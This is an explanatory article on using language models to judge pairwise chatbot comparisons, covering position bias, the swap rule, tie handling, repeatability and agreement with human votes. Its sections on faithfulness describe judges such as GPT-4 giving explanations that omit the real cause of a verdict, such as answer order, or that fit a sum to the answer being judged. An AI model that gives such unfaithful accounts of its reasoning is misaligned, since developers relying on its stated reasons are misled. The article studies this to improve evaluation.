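# Using frontier language models to judge chatbot responses, and how far to trust their explanations

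## What it means to ask a language model which response is better

Developers and researchers often use one language model to evaluate another's output. In a pairwise comparison, the evaluating model, called the judge, receives a user's prompt and two responses to it. The judge then produces a verdict, which is either its choice of the better response or a tie, and an explanation, which is the text it gives to justify the verdict.

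*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) prints one such comparison in full. A user asks about business etiquette in Japan, and two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a small open model called Vicuna-13B, each answer with a list of seven short points. Both lists cover greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. GPT-3.5 also gives advice on dress and on learning a few Japanese phrases, while Vicuna includes formal meetings and indirect communication. The judge, GPT-4, chooses GPT-3.5's answer. Its explanation is that this answer is more detailed and better organised, and covers dress and language, which the other leaves out. GPT-4 therefore rates it more useful to someone who wants to understand Japanese business etiquette.

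Some users put the same comparison to a panel of judges and combine their verdicts. In late 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote LLM Council as a weekend project. The program sends a question to four models from competing companies, then has each model evaluate the others' answers with the names removed. VentureBeat reported that when Karpathy used it to read a book, the models consistently praised GPT-5.1's answers as the most insightful, while he found them "too wordy" and preferred Gemini's.

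Language models are appealing as judges partly because many of the questions people ask chatbots have no answer key. A program can mark a multiple-choice test, but it can't mark advice on etiquette in Japan the same way. Older automatic measures count the words a response shares with a reference answer, so they fail when two good answers have few words in common. People can compare such answers, but this is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues used 58 raters, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on answers to 80 questions. A language model can do the same work quickly, and it also gives reasons for preferring one response, which a score alone does not provide.

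That second attraction was there from the start. In *Vicuna* (2023), the blog post announcing the chatbot of that name, a group of university researchers called LMSYS had GPT-4 give answers from five chatbots a score out of ten. The group praised the "detailed explanations" that came with the scores, though in a footnote it called the exercise "fun and non-scientific". The paper by Zheng and colleagues followed within months and named the method "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It also introduced two sources of human votes: MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply.

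Zheng and colleagues listed scalability and explainability as two key benefits of the method, but they tested the judge's verdicts more thoroughly than its explanations. They compared the verdicts with thousands of human votes, and GPT-4 agreed with the votes more than 80% of the time when ties were excluded. Their evidence for explainability was mainly that the judge produced explanations, and they included an example. Two years later, in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of judges that explain themselves and found that none had tested whether the explanations reflect how the judge reached its result. The studies had either checked whether the explanations were coherent or stable, or not evaluated them at all.

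### Human preference as the standard

Researchers usually check a judge against human preference, meaning which response people choose when they see the same two. This standard makes sense for a product meant to serve people, but it is less stable than the phrase "human preference" suggests.

People do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%). The sample is tiny, but the result fits the expectation that a single human vote is less reliable when the choice is close.

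Different people also draw the line between a preference and a tie in different places. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people rated 120 pairs of answers and agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 (a measure for several raters on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In 63% of their disagreements, one person saw a tie where another saw a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa (the equivalent measure for two raters) of 0.68. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) found a stronger version of this pattern for research ideas, with human annotators giving exactly the same verdict on 44% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 10%. How an experimenter counts ties can therefore make the same raters appear to disagree often or hardly at all.

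Some disagreement is not error, because people want different things. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk with pairs of chatbots drawn from 28 models. Participants' preferences differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. The criterion also mattered. Participants declared a tie 10% of the time when asked which chatbot was better overall, but 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety.

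Researchers add to the confusion by using the same term for different criteria. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how "fluency" was defined for the judge in three papers that used SummEval, a collection of human ratings of summaries. One paper used the human raters' definition but added irrelevant material, one wrote its own, and one gave none. A claim that a judge matches human preference is therefore incomplete unless the researchers state whose preference they measured, on what criterion, and how they counted ties.

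### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, which the social sciences developed for things like intelligence and political attitudes, distinguishes reliability from validity. An instrument is reliable if repeated measurements give the same result, and valid if it measures what its user intended. Random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity, so a reliable instrument can still be wrong in the same way every time.

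*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives a clear example of a judge that is consistent but inaccurate, though it tested small models that nobody would now choose as judges. Tiwari uses "reliability" more broadly than measurement theory does, to include agreement with people. LLaMA-3-8B scored each of 300 responses three times on a scale of 0 to 100, and gave 97.3% of them the same score every time. Nine human raters scored the same responses and agreed closely with one another. The model's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.275 and averaged 23 points higher, errors that repeated scoring would not have revealed.

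Much research on judges tests something close to reliability by checking that the verdict stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as different formatting. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a thermometer stuck at one reading would pass every such test. They therefore measured both invariance, the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, the probability that a verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct one. Neither limits the other. A judge that always returns the same verdict scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity, while one that reverses its verdict after every edit scores 0 on invariance and 1 on sensitivity.

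The experiment asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits to the claims changed the right answer. Such an edit might turn "in this basin" into "in all basins", or delete a hedge. With the judges set to comparable levels of invariance, their verdicts held after 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed after 31.9% of the edits that mattered. These figures do not carry over to comparing two chatbots, which is a different task from judging a single claim, but there too a judge can be consistent without responding to quality. A judge that always picked the longer response would give the same verdict every time, whichever response came first.

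A judge's agreement with people is better evidence of validity than its repeatability, but it can also mislead. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors given only the surface form of two responses could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with such votes fairly often without weighing the content of either response.

GPT-4's verdict on the etiquette answers changed when Zheng and colleagues reversed their order. With Vicuna's answer first, GPT-4 chose it. The new explanation was that Vicuna's answer was more detailed, with advice on using titles, avoiding direct eye contact and communicating indirectly.

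### Four questions about an explanation

With both explanations side by side, it becomes possible to separate four things that a reader might mean by calling an explanation good.

One is that it is convincing. Either of GPT-4's explanations, read alone, probably would be, because each cites particular points from the answers and draws a sensible conclusion. Zheng and colleagues have some evidence that GPT-4's judgments are persuasive in general. When one of their raters had chosen differently from GPT-4, they showed the rater GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. The raters said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. These figures measure persuasion, and would be the same whether GPT-4 had corrected the raters or misled them.

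Another is that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that produced the verdict. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is, and argued that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading. Someone who already knew how the model had reached its output would not need the explanation. Testing faithfulness takes an experiment, and a simple one is to swap the two answers. Here, the verdict followed the order even though the content stayed the same, and neither explanation mentions order. A single swap could reflect chance variation between runs, so a careful experimenter would repeat each order several times. Still, the pattern fits the finding of *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) that judges often decide for "unacknowledged reasons".

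An unfaithful explanation can still include reasons that affected the verdict. GPT-4's choice may have depended partly on the level of detail, with the order of the answers deciding it because they were otherwise nearly equal. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree because every explanation simplifies the process behind it and would therefore fail a strict test.

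An explanation is sound if its claims about the responses are true and support the verdict, regardless of what produced the verdict. A reader can check this against the two responses without knowing anything about the judge. The details in both of GPT-4's explanations are accurate, since GPT-3.5's answer covers dress and Vicuna's covers eye contact. But the explanations call different answers more detailed, so at most one of them is sound as a whole. Suppose a careful reader decides that GPT-3.5's answer really is more detailed and useful. Then GPT-4's original explanation is sound, but if the order of the answers determined the verdict, it is also unfaithful, because the good argument it gives is not why GPT-4 chose that answer.

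An explanation can also be faithful but unsound. Suppose GPT-4 had chosen Vicuna's answer and explained that only Vicuna covers gift giving, when in fact both lists do. Suppose too that this misreading decided the verdict, so that GPT-4 would change it if someone pointed out the gift advice in the other list. The explanation would be a bad argument, but it would accurately report the reason for the verdict, which would be useful to a developer who wants to know why the judge goes wrong.

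Real cases can be harder to classify. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, the question is how much a customer paid for some books, and the two answers are $115 and $295. GPT-4 chose $295 as correct and wrote that 100, 90 and 90 add up to $295. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 found when given the question without the answers. Its explanation is therefore unsound. It may be partly faithful, since GPT-4 does seem to have chosen the answer it took to be correct. But the written-out sum looks like an independent check, when its total appears to have come from the answer GPT-4 was judging.

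The remaining question is whether the explanation helps a reader predict the judge's next verdict. Researchers call this simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured it by having other models guess how a model would answer a slightly altered question, once without its explanation of the original answer and once with it. Their score is the gain in accuracy as a share of the gain that was possible:

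(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, on yes-or-no tasks such as diagnosing heart disease from a patient's profile, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. These explanations help predict what a model will do, but between 5% and 15% of them led all five guessing models to a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve.

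GPT-4's first explanation of the etiquette verdict fails in a similar way. A reader who believed that GPT-4 had chosen GPT-3.5's answer for its detail would wrongly expect the same choice after the swap.

Mayne and colleagues treat prediction as a test of faithfulness. It is among the most practical tests available, but an explanation can help a reader predict verdicts without being faithful. A reader who saw many of GPT-4's explanations might notice that "more detailed" usually describes whichever answer came first, and could then predict its verdicts rather well from explanations that never mention order. A prediction can also be right without any help from the explanation. In one experiment in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), models had to guess how another model had classified film reviews, in a sample chosen so that the other model was wrong half the time. Their guesses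 matched the reviews' true labels in more than 90% of cases but the other model's answers in only about half, because they had classified the reviews themselves. Someone can likewise predict a judge's verdicts by working out which response is better, and will score well as long as the judge is right. Mayne and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy that their guessing models reach without the explanation from the accuracy they reach with it.

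## How a comparison is run, and how its set-up changes the verdict

GPT-4 reversed its verdict on the two etiquette answers when only their order changed. The person running a comparison chooses that order, and also what to ask the judge, what to hide from it, what form the verdict takes, how many times to ask, and how to combine the results. Any of these choices can change which chatbot comes out ahead.

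### Writing the instruction

The instruction should tell the judge what "better" means. Here is a short model prompt for a general comparison of two chatbots, to which the experimenter adds the request and the responses:

> Below are a user's request to a chatbot and two responses, Response 1 and Response 2. Decide which response would be more useful to the user. Consider accuracy first, then whether the response covers everything the user asked for, then clarity. Give no credit for extra length unless the user needs what it adds. In at most 150 words, explain your choice and quote the passages that decided it. End with one line reading "Verdict: 1", "Verdict: 2" or "Verdict: tie". Choose a tie if you would expect the user to have no preference.

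The prompt ranks its criteria because good qualities often conflict. Many published prompts list criteria without ranking them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes two prompts that could produce different verdicts. The prompt for the main experiment tells the judge to consider depth and level of detail, among other things. The other, from the automated chatbot ranking Arena-Hard-Auto, asks whether the answers are concise. A long, thorough answer could win under the first and lose under the second. GPT-4 justified both of its etiquette verdicts by calling the winner more detailed, which is a good reason only if the user wanted detail.

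Judges also seem to change their criteria from one pair to the next. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair of answers, it contradicted itself 16% less often when the order of the answers changed.

For questions with a known answer, the experimenter can put that answer in the prompt, which helps with mistakes like the $295 bookshop total. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 of 20 with a reference solution. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) likewise gave its judges reference answers to factual questions and asked only whether a response was true or false.

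### Hiding the authors and fixing the format

The experimenter should remove the chatbots' names, including any sentence in which a chatbot identifies itself, because judges may respond to a name or favour their own outputs. Even neutral labels can affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, pairs of near-identical answers. With the default labels, it favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs and the second in 0%. After they renamed the assistants, it favoured the first in 11% and the second in 29%. Claude-v1 had apparently been responding to the name "Assistant A" as well as to the answer's position.

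A fixed verdict line lets a program count the results, but the choices offered affect what the judge picks. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, all held to about a tenth of the article's length. They ran the comparison with and without the option of declaring a tie, and with the article placed either before or after the summaries. In six of the eight combinations of judge and article position, allowing ties made verdicts on overall quality less consistent when the two summaries were swapped. Outright reversals usually became rarer, but judges often picked a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet with the article first, allowing ties raised the share of pairs it judged inconsistently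 from 53% to 70%.

A judge can also score each response separately, which can produce a different winner from a direct comparison. Feng and colleagues measured how often the response with the higher separate score also won the direct comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, it did in 78% of cases when the responses came from models of clearly different ability, but in only 42% when they all came from one model.

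### Running both orders

Position bias is a tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears. Telling the judge to ignore the order does not remove this bias. Feng and colleagues included such an instruction in their main prompt, but their 13 judges still gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 57% of the closely matched pairs when the order changed.

The usual remedy is the swap rule, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a response wins only if the judge prefers it both times. Any other result counts as a tie. To measure the effect of order, they had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of these pairs, favoured whichever answer came first on 30%, and favoured whichever came second on 5%.

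Suppose a judge with those rates compares chatbots X and Y on 100 prompts and has to pick a winner every time:

| Verdicts across the two orders | Prompts | Result under the swap rule |
|---|---|---|
| X both times | 40 | Win for X |
| Y both times | 25 | Win for Y |
| The first response both times | 30 | Tie |
| The second response both times | 5 | Tie |

X would win 70 to 30 if it were always put first, but lose 55 to 45 if Y were. Under the swap rule, X wins 40 to 25, with 35 ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives X 57.5%, the average of its 70% and 45% in the two orders. Dropping the ties gives X 62%.

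The judge in this example never rated two responses as equally good. All 35 ties are reversals, so a report should list them separately from pairs that the judge rated equal in both orders. A judge with a tie option can also choose X in one order and a tie in the other. The strict rule counts that as a tie. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, uses a lenient version that counts it as a win for X.

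Verdicts that stay the same when the two responses are swapped are more accurate on average. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs labelled for objective correctness. The judges' first verdicts matched the label on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the swap left the verdict unchanged, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it reversed the verdict. Because first verdicts on the reversed pairs were about as accurate as chance, counting those pairs as ties loses little.

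The rule's losses on one benchmark can exceed its gains on another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that it raised one Gemini Flash model's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench by 4.7 percentage points, but lowered every tested model's score by 3 to 13 points on deliberately deceptive pairs from the LLMBar benchmark. Those pairs have a clear right answer, and the rule turned some correct verdicts into ties. Showing each pair once in a random order takes less compute and balances position bias over many pairs, but any single verdict can still be biased.

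### Separating preference from position

Graded verdicts allow a finer calculation. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts five possible verdicts into numbers, from +2 (the first response is much better) through 0 (a tie) to −2 (the second is much better). The judge's preference for a response, *q*, changes sign when that response moves to the second position, while its preference for the first position, *b*, does not. If *v*₁ is the verdict with the response first and *v*₂ the verdict with it second, then:

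*v*₁ = *q* + *b* and *v*₂ = −*q* + *b*

so *q* = (*v*₁ − *v*₂) ÷ 2 and *b* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂) ÷ 2

If a judge rates the response much better (+2) when it comes first and tied (0) when it comes second, *q* and *b* both equal 1. The judge slightly prefers the response and slightly favours the first position. The method assumes that the steps between verdicts are equal, and it works less well at the ends of the scale, where a response already rated "much better" can't be rated any higher.

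With simple win-or-lose verdicts, the reversal rate alone can sometimes reveal position bias. A noisy judge that ignores position and picks its preferred response with probability *p* in each order will reverse itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 50%. A judge that ignores content and picks the first position with probability *r* will reverse its verdict whenever it picks the same position twice. This happens with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)², which never falls below 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) used this reasoning on a Gemma model that reversed 78.8% of its verdicts. Noise alone cannot explain a rate that high, but such a judge would produce it by picking the first response about 88% of the time. A rate below 50% doesn't show whether a judge is biased, because noise and a milder bias can both cause it.

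### How much position matters now

The best models of early 2026 rarely reversed their verdicts on ordinary pairs. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran the swap test on 17 judges in March and April of that year. On average, 9.9% of verdicts changed on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, with large differences between judges:

| Judge | Verdicts changed, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed, JudgeBench |
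|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |

Comparing 3.5% with GPT-4's 35% from 2023 would exaggerate the progress, because the earlier test used near-identical answers. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so these figures may not apply to the same models in normal use.

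Feng and colleagues' closely matched pairs allow a fairer comparison because one model wrote all the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were inconsistent across the two answer orders on 25% of these pairs, and GPT-5-Chat's on 44%. People found these pairs hard too. When different graduate students judged each order, their verdicts conflicted on 33% of pairs, though that figure includes ordinary disagreement between people.

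A model's position bias can vary in both size and direction. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries from SummEval, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second position. It chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of the 908 comparisons classed as biased, and the first in both orders in one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the same model chose the first response about half the time, within about four percentage points of 50%.

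Prompt layout may explain some of these differences. When Zarei and colleagues placed the article before the two summaries and allowed no ties, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first, in both orders, for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. With the article after the summaries, those figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. The same may not hold for chatbot responses, but an experimenter who moves the user's request within the prompt should measure position bias again.

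### Repeating the comparison

A judge can also give different verdicts on an identical prompt, because language models usually generate text with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare each of 29 pairs of responses 50 times. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the most common verdict for that pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts were flips. The median flip rate was lower, at 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of pairs had rates above 20%.

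Flip rates understate how often two single runs would disagree. If 7 of 50 verdicts on a pair are flips (14%), two runs picked at random will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

Yagubyan's study was a demanding test because both responses in each pair were good. It also randomised the order of the responses between runs, so its results mix the effect of order with the variation between identical runs. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* separated the two by comparing swapped prompts with exact repeats. For one judge, Qwen3.5, swapping the order reversed 60.9% of verdicts, while repeating the same prompt reversed 10.5%.

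Lowering the temperature to zero should make the output the same every time. In Yagubyan's experiment it cut the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some variation can remain because of how a provider's computers process requests.

Taking the majority verdict over several runs also helps. A single run matched the 50-run majority 87% of the time, the majority of three runs about 90%, and the majority of eleven runs 95%. For the less stable half of the pairs, reaching 90% took 15 runs. But repetition cannot remove a bias that affects every run. In tests on JudgeBench by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.98 out of 1 for repeatability, yet it changed 37% of its verdicts when the order of the two responses changed. The experimenter should therefore split the repeats equally between the two orders. They can take the majority in each order, apply the swap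 rule to the two majorities, and count wins, losses and ties across all the prompts.

Even with these precautions, the wording of the prompt can change the verdict. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning as the first and tried both on ten pairs. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Feng and colleagues found that different prompts made little difference to how consistent Qwen3-4B was. These results can both be true, because a judge can contradict itself equally often under two prompts while choosing different winners.

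### Explanation first or verdict first

The model prompt above asks for the explanation before the verdict. Each word a language model writes depends on the text before it, so an explanation written first can influence the verdict and carry its mistakes into it, while one written afterwards cannot. An explanation written afterwards may still correctly describe what led to the verdict, or it may be made up to fit. An explanation written first may also be made up to fit a preference, since the model may already favour one response before it starts writing. The order therefore shows only whether the explanation could have influenced the verdict, not whether it is faithful.

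The evidence on which order gives better verdicts is mixed. Feng and colleagues compared judges that explained first with the same judges giving only a verdict. When the answers differed clearly in quality, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent without the explanation. On closely matched answers, seven became less consistent and six more so, and some of the changes were large:

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, explanation first | Inconsistent pairs, verdict only |
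|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41% | 65% |

They suggest that weaker models need the explanation and the strongest do not. GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit this pattern, since it was among the least consistent judges and still improved without an explanation.

Zarei and colleagues had judges write an analysis of the summaries before comparing them on one criterion at a time. Without a tie option, the analysis reduced inconsistency in five of eight settings and increased it in three. With both the analysis and a tie option, inconsistency was 44% to 65% lower than with neither. Much of that reduction came from judges calling the summaries equal in both orders, which they did in more than half of the comparisons. They picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, so this set-up may not help a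 researcher who needs a ranking.

Both of those experiments measured consistency. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also measured accuracy, on a different task. Its judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, read one medical or scientific answer at a time and decided whether it met a given criterion. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority verdict of three stronger models. Giving the verdict before the explanation was the most accurate order in five of eight settings. In seven of eight settings, the explanation supported the verdict more often when it came second than when it came first. Verdicts were most repeatable when the judges gave no explanation.

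Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a faulty explanation and then follow it. That could account for the worse results when the explanation comes first, but not for why an explanation after the verdict would give better results than none, since the judge has already chosen by the time it writes one. Any real difference must come from the instruction to explain, which the judge reads before choosing. The change also made judges more likely to say that a criterion was met, so they correctly passed more of the answers that met it and wrongly passed more of those that did not.

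Models with built-in reasoning complicate all these comparisons. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, can reason before it writes its visible answer, so a verdict at the top of that answer may still follow a long analysis. Asking such a model for its verdict first mainly changes the order of the visible answer.

None of these results is conclusive for a current frontier model comparing two chatbots. An experimenter can test both response orders on a sample of prompts and compare the verdicts with human choices.

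### Reading only the first token

Some evaluation programs take the verdict from the judge's token probabilities instead of waiting for a full answer. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible token. The program compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token and treats the likelier one as the verdict. This is quick and gives a measure of confidence, but it can misstate position bias in two ways.

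One problem is that the judge may not begin by naming a winner. Suppose it would begin with "Both" 95% of the time, "A" 4% and "B" 1%. The program would record a four-to-one preference for A, although the judge would usually have compared the responses first and might then have chosen B. If "A" is just a more common way to begin a sentence, the program would find a bias towards the first position that is absent from the written verdicts.

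The other problem is that the first token comes before any explanation. In tests by Feng and colleagues, explaining first made Qwen3-30B much steadier and DeepSeek-V3 less steady. Measuring position bias from the first token could therefore make one judge look more sensitive to order than it is in actual use, and another look less sensitive. It is safer to measure the bias from the same verdicts the experimenter will count.

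### Circular verdicts

With three or more chatbots, a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case no ranking fits all three verdicts.

This can happen even when the judge applies its criteria consistently. Suppose it prefers whichever response is better on at least two of three qualities, and the responses rank as follows:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
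| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

If response A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and tone, a judge that chooses whichever response wins on more criteria will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Giving the criteria a strict order of priority avoids this cycle.

Most contradictions seem to come from the order in which the answers are shown. Feng and colleagues counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change for a judge's comparisons of six answers to form a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on closely matched answers, the average was 4.1 of 30 verdicts. Every pair that fails the swap test requires at least one change, and a quarter of the 15 pairs failed, or about 3.8 per question. That leaves only about 0.3 changes per question for contradictions between pairs.

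Zarei and colleagues found much the same when they looked only at sets of three summaries in which the judge had picked a consistent winner for every pair. At most 1.7% of these sets were circular, and in four of the eight settings none were. However, few sets qualified. In the worst case only 117 of 800 did, so the swap rule removed most of the contradictions but left most of the articles without a full ranking.

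## How often the verdicts match human preferences

A judge can give the same verdict on every run, regardless of which response comes first, and still choose responses that most people would reject. Researchers check for this by collecting human votes on the same pairs and counting how often the judge's verdicts match them.

### The MT-Bench result

The usual reference point is the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. Six models answered the 80 questions, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training. Fifty-eight raters cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and GPT-4 judged the pairs under the swap rule. Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen rater give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

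| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| First question, ties excluded | 85% | 81% |
| First question, ties counted | 66% | 63% |
| Follow-up question, ties excluded | 85% | 82% |
| Follow-up question, ties counted | 66% | 67% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

The 85% figure leaves out about a third of the data. On the first question, GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner in 859 of 1,343 comparisons. The rest include every pair on which GPT-4 reversed its verdict, since the swap rule counts those as ties. Excluding ties therefore removes many of the pairs that were hardest for GPT-4 to judge.

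Excluding ties raises the agreement rates of weak judges most. On about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83% of the time when ties were excluded, and GPT-4 did so 87% of the time. With ties counted, GPT-3.5 fell to 54% and GPT-4 to 64%. GPT-3.5 scored almost as well as GPT-4 without ties because it gave fewer firm verdicts that could be wrong.

Agreement also rose with the gap between the two chatbots' win rates, from about 70% when the rates were similar to nearly 100% when one chatbot was much stronger. An average over many pairs therefore depends on which chatbots the experimenter included. A developer comparing two versions of the same product should expect agreement nearer 70%.

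### Correcting for chance

Two raters who voted at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. *p*ₑ equals the product of the two raters' rates of choosing each option, summed over all the options.

If two raters each choose between two options equally often, they would agree by chance 50% of the time. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people then gives a kappa of 0.70 (0.35 ÷ 0.50), and the 81% agreement between people gives 0.62. With three equally common options, chance agreement is 33%, so 66% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.49.

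Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one chatbot wins most comparisons, as *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes. Suppose a judge and a person each prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y on 90% of prompts. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17. The judge's verdicts correctly show that the person usually prefers X, but they are little help in predicting the prompts on which the person prefers Y.

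### How a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

GPT-4's 85% agreement with people is higher than the 81% between people, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it judges better than a person does. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that chooses A agrees with two of the three people.

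A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are two options, and each rater independently gives the majority answer with the same probability *p* on every pair. Two raters agree when both give the majority answer or both give the other one:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.81, so *p* ≈ 0.89

A judge that always gave the majority answer would agree with a randomly chosen rater 89% of the time. This would be higher than the 81% agreement between two human raters because the judge would never depart from the majority.

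The assumption that *p* is the same for every pair is strong, because some pairs are obvious and others are not. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 62% of pairs and people split evenly on the other 38%. Two people would again agree 81% of the time (62% plus half of 38%), but no judge could do better than 81%, since any verdict on an evenly split pair matches only half the raters. These two cases are the extremes, so if people agree 81% of the time on two-way choices, the ceiling for a judge is between 81% and 89%.

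Zheng and colleagues estimated the ceiling directly. The majority vote matched an individual rater 90% of the time without ties, which they call the upper bound, while GPT-4 matched the majority 85% of the time. The 90% probably reflects how few people voted on each pair rather than confirming the simple model. The 1,343 votes on the first question covered only 821 comparisons, and each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. With two raters and no ties, both match the majority when they agree, and each gets half credit when they don't. If they agree 81% of the time, the match rate is 81% plus half of the remaining 19%, or about 90%, whatever the pairs are like.

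The four-point gap between 85% and 81% is also less certain than it looks. The 81% is based on 479 pairs of votes, which gives a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points even if the votes were independent. And the two figures cover different comparisons, because the 85% leaves out GPT-4's ties and reversals, while the 81% leaves out people's ties.

A fairer test puts a person in the judge's position by comparing that person's ratings with the rest of the group's. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) did this with ratings of software documentation. In one dataset, six volunteers rated how well each of 400 notes explained why a programmer had changed some code. On the 200 notes that divided the volunteers most, their agreement with one another was only 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, while GPT-4's agreement with their median was 0.63. Comparing each volunteer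 with the median of the other five raised the human figure to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant. Across all 400 notes, GPT-4 was slightly behind, at 0.75 against 0.78.

Looking only at disputed items can also make a judge seem better than human raters. If a researcher picks items because certain raters disagreed, those raters will necessarily agree poorly on them, while anyone whose ratings weren't used in the selection is unaffected. In a set of code summaries, He and colleagues selected the items on which two raters disagreed and treated a third rater as the judge. The third rater appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same items was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

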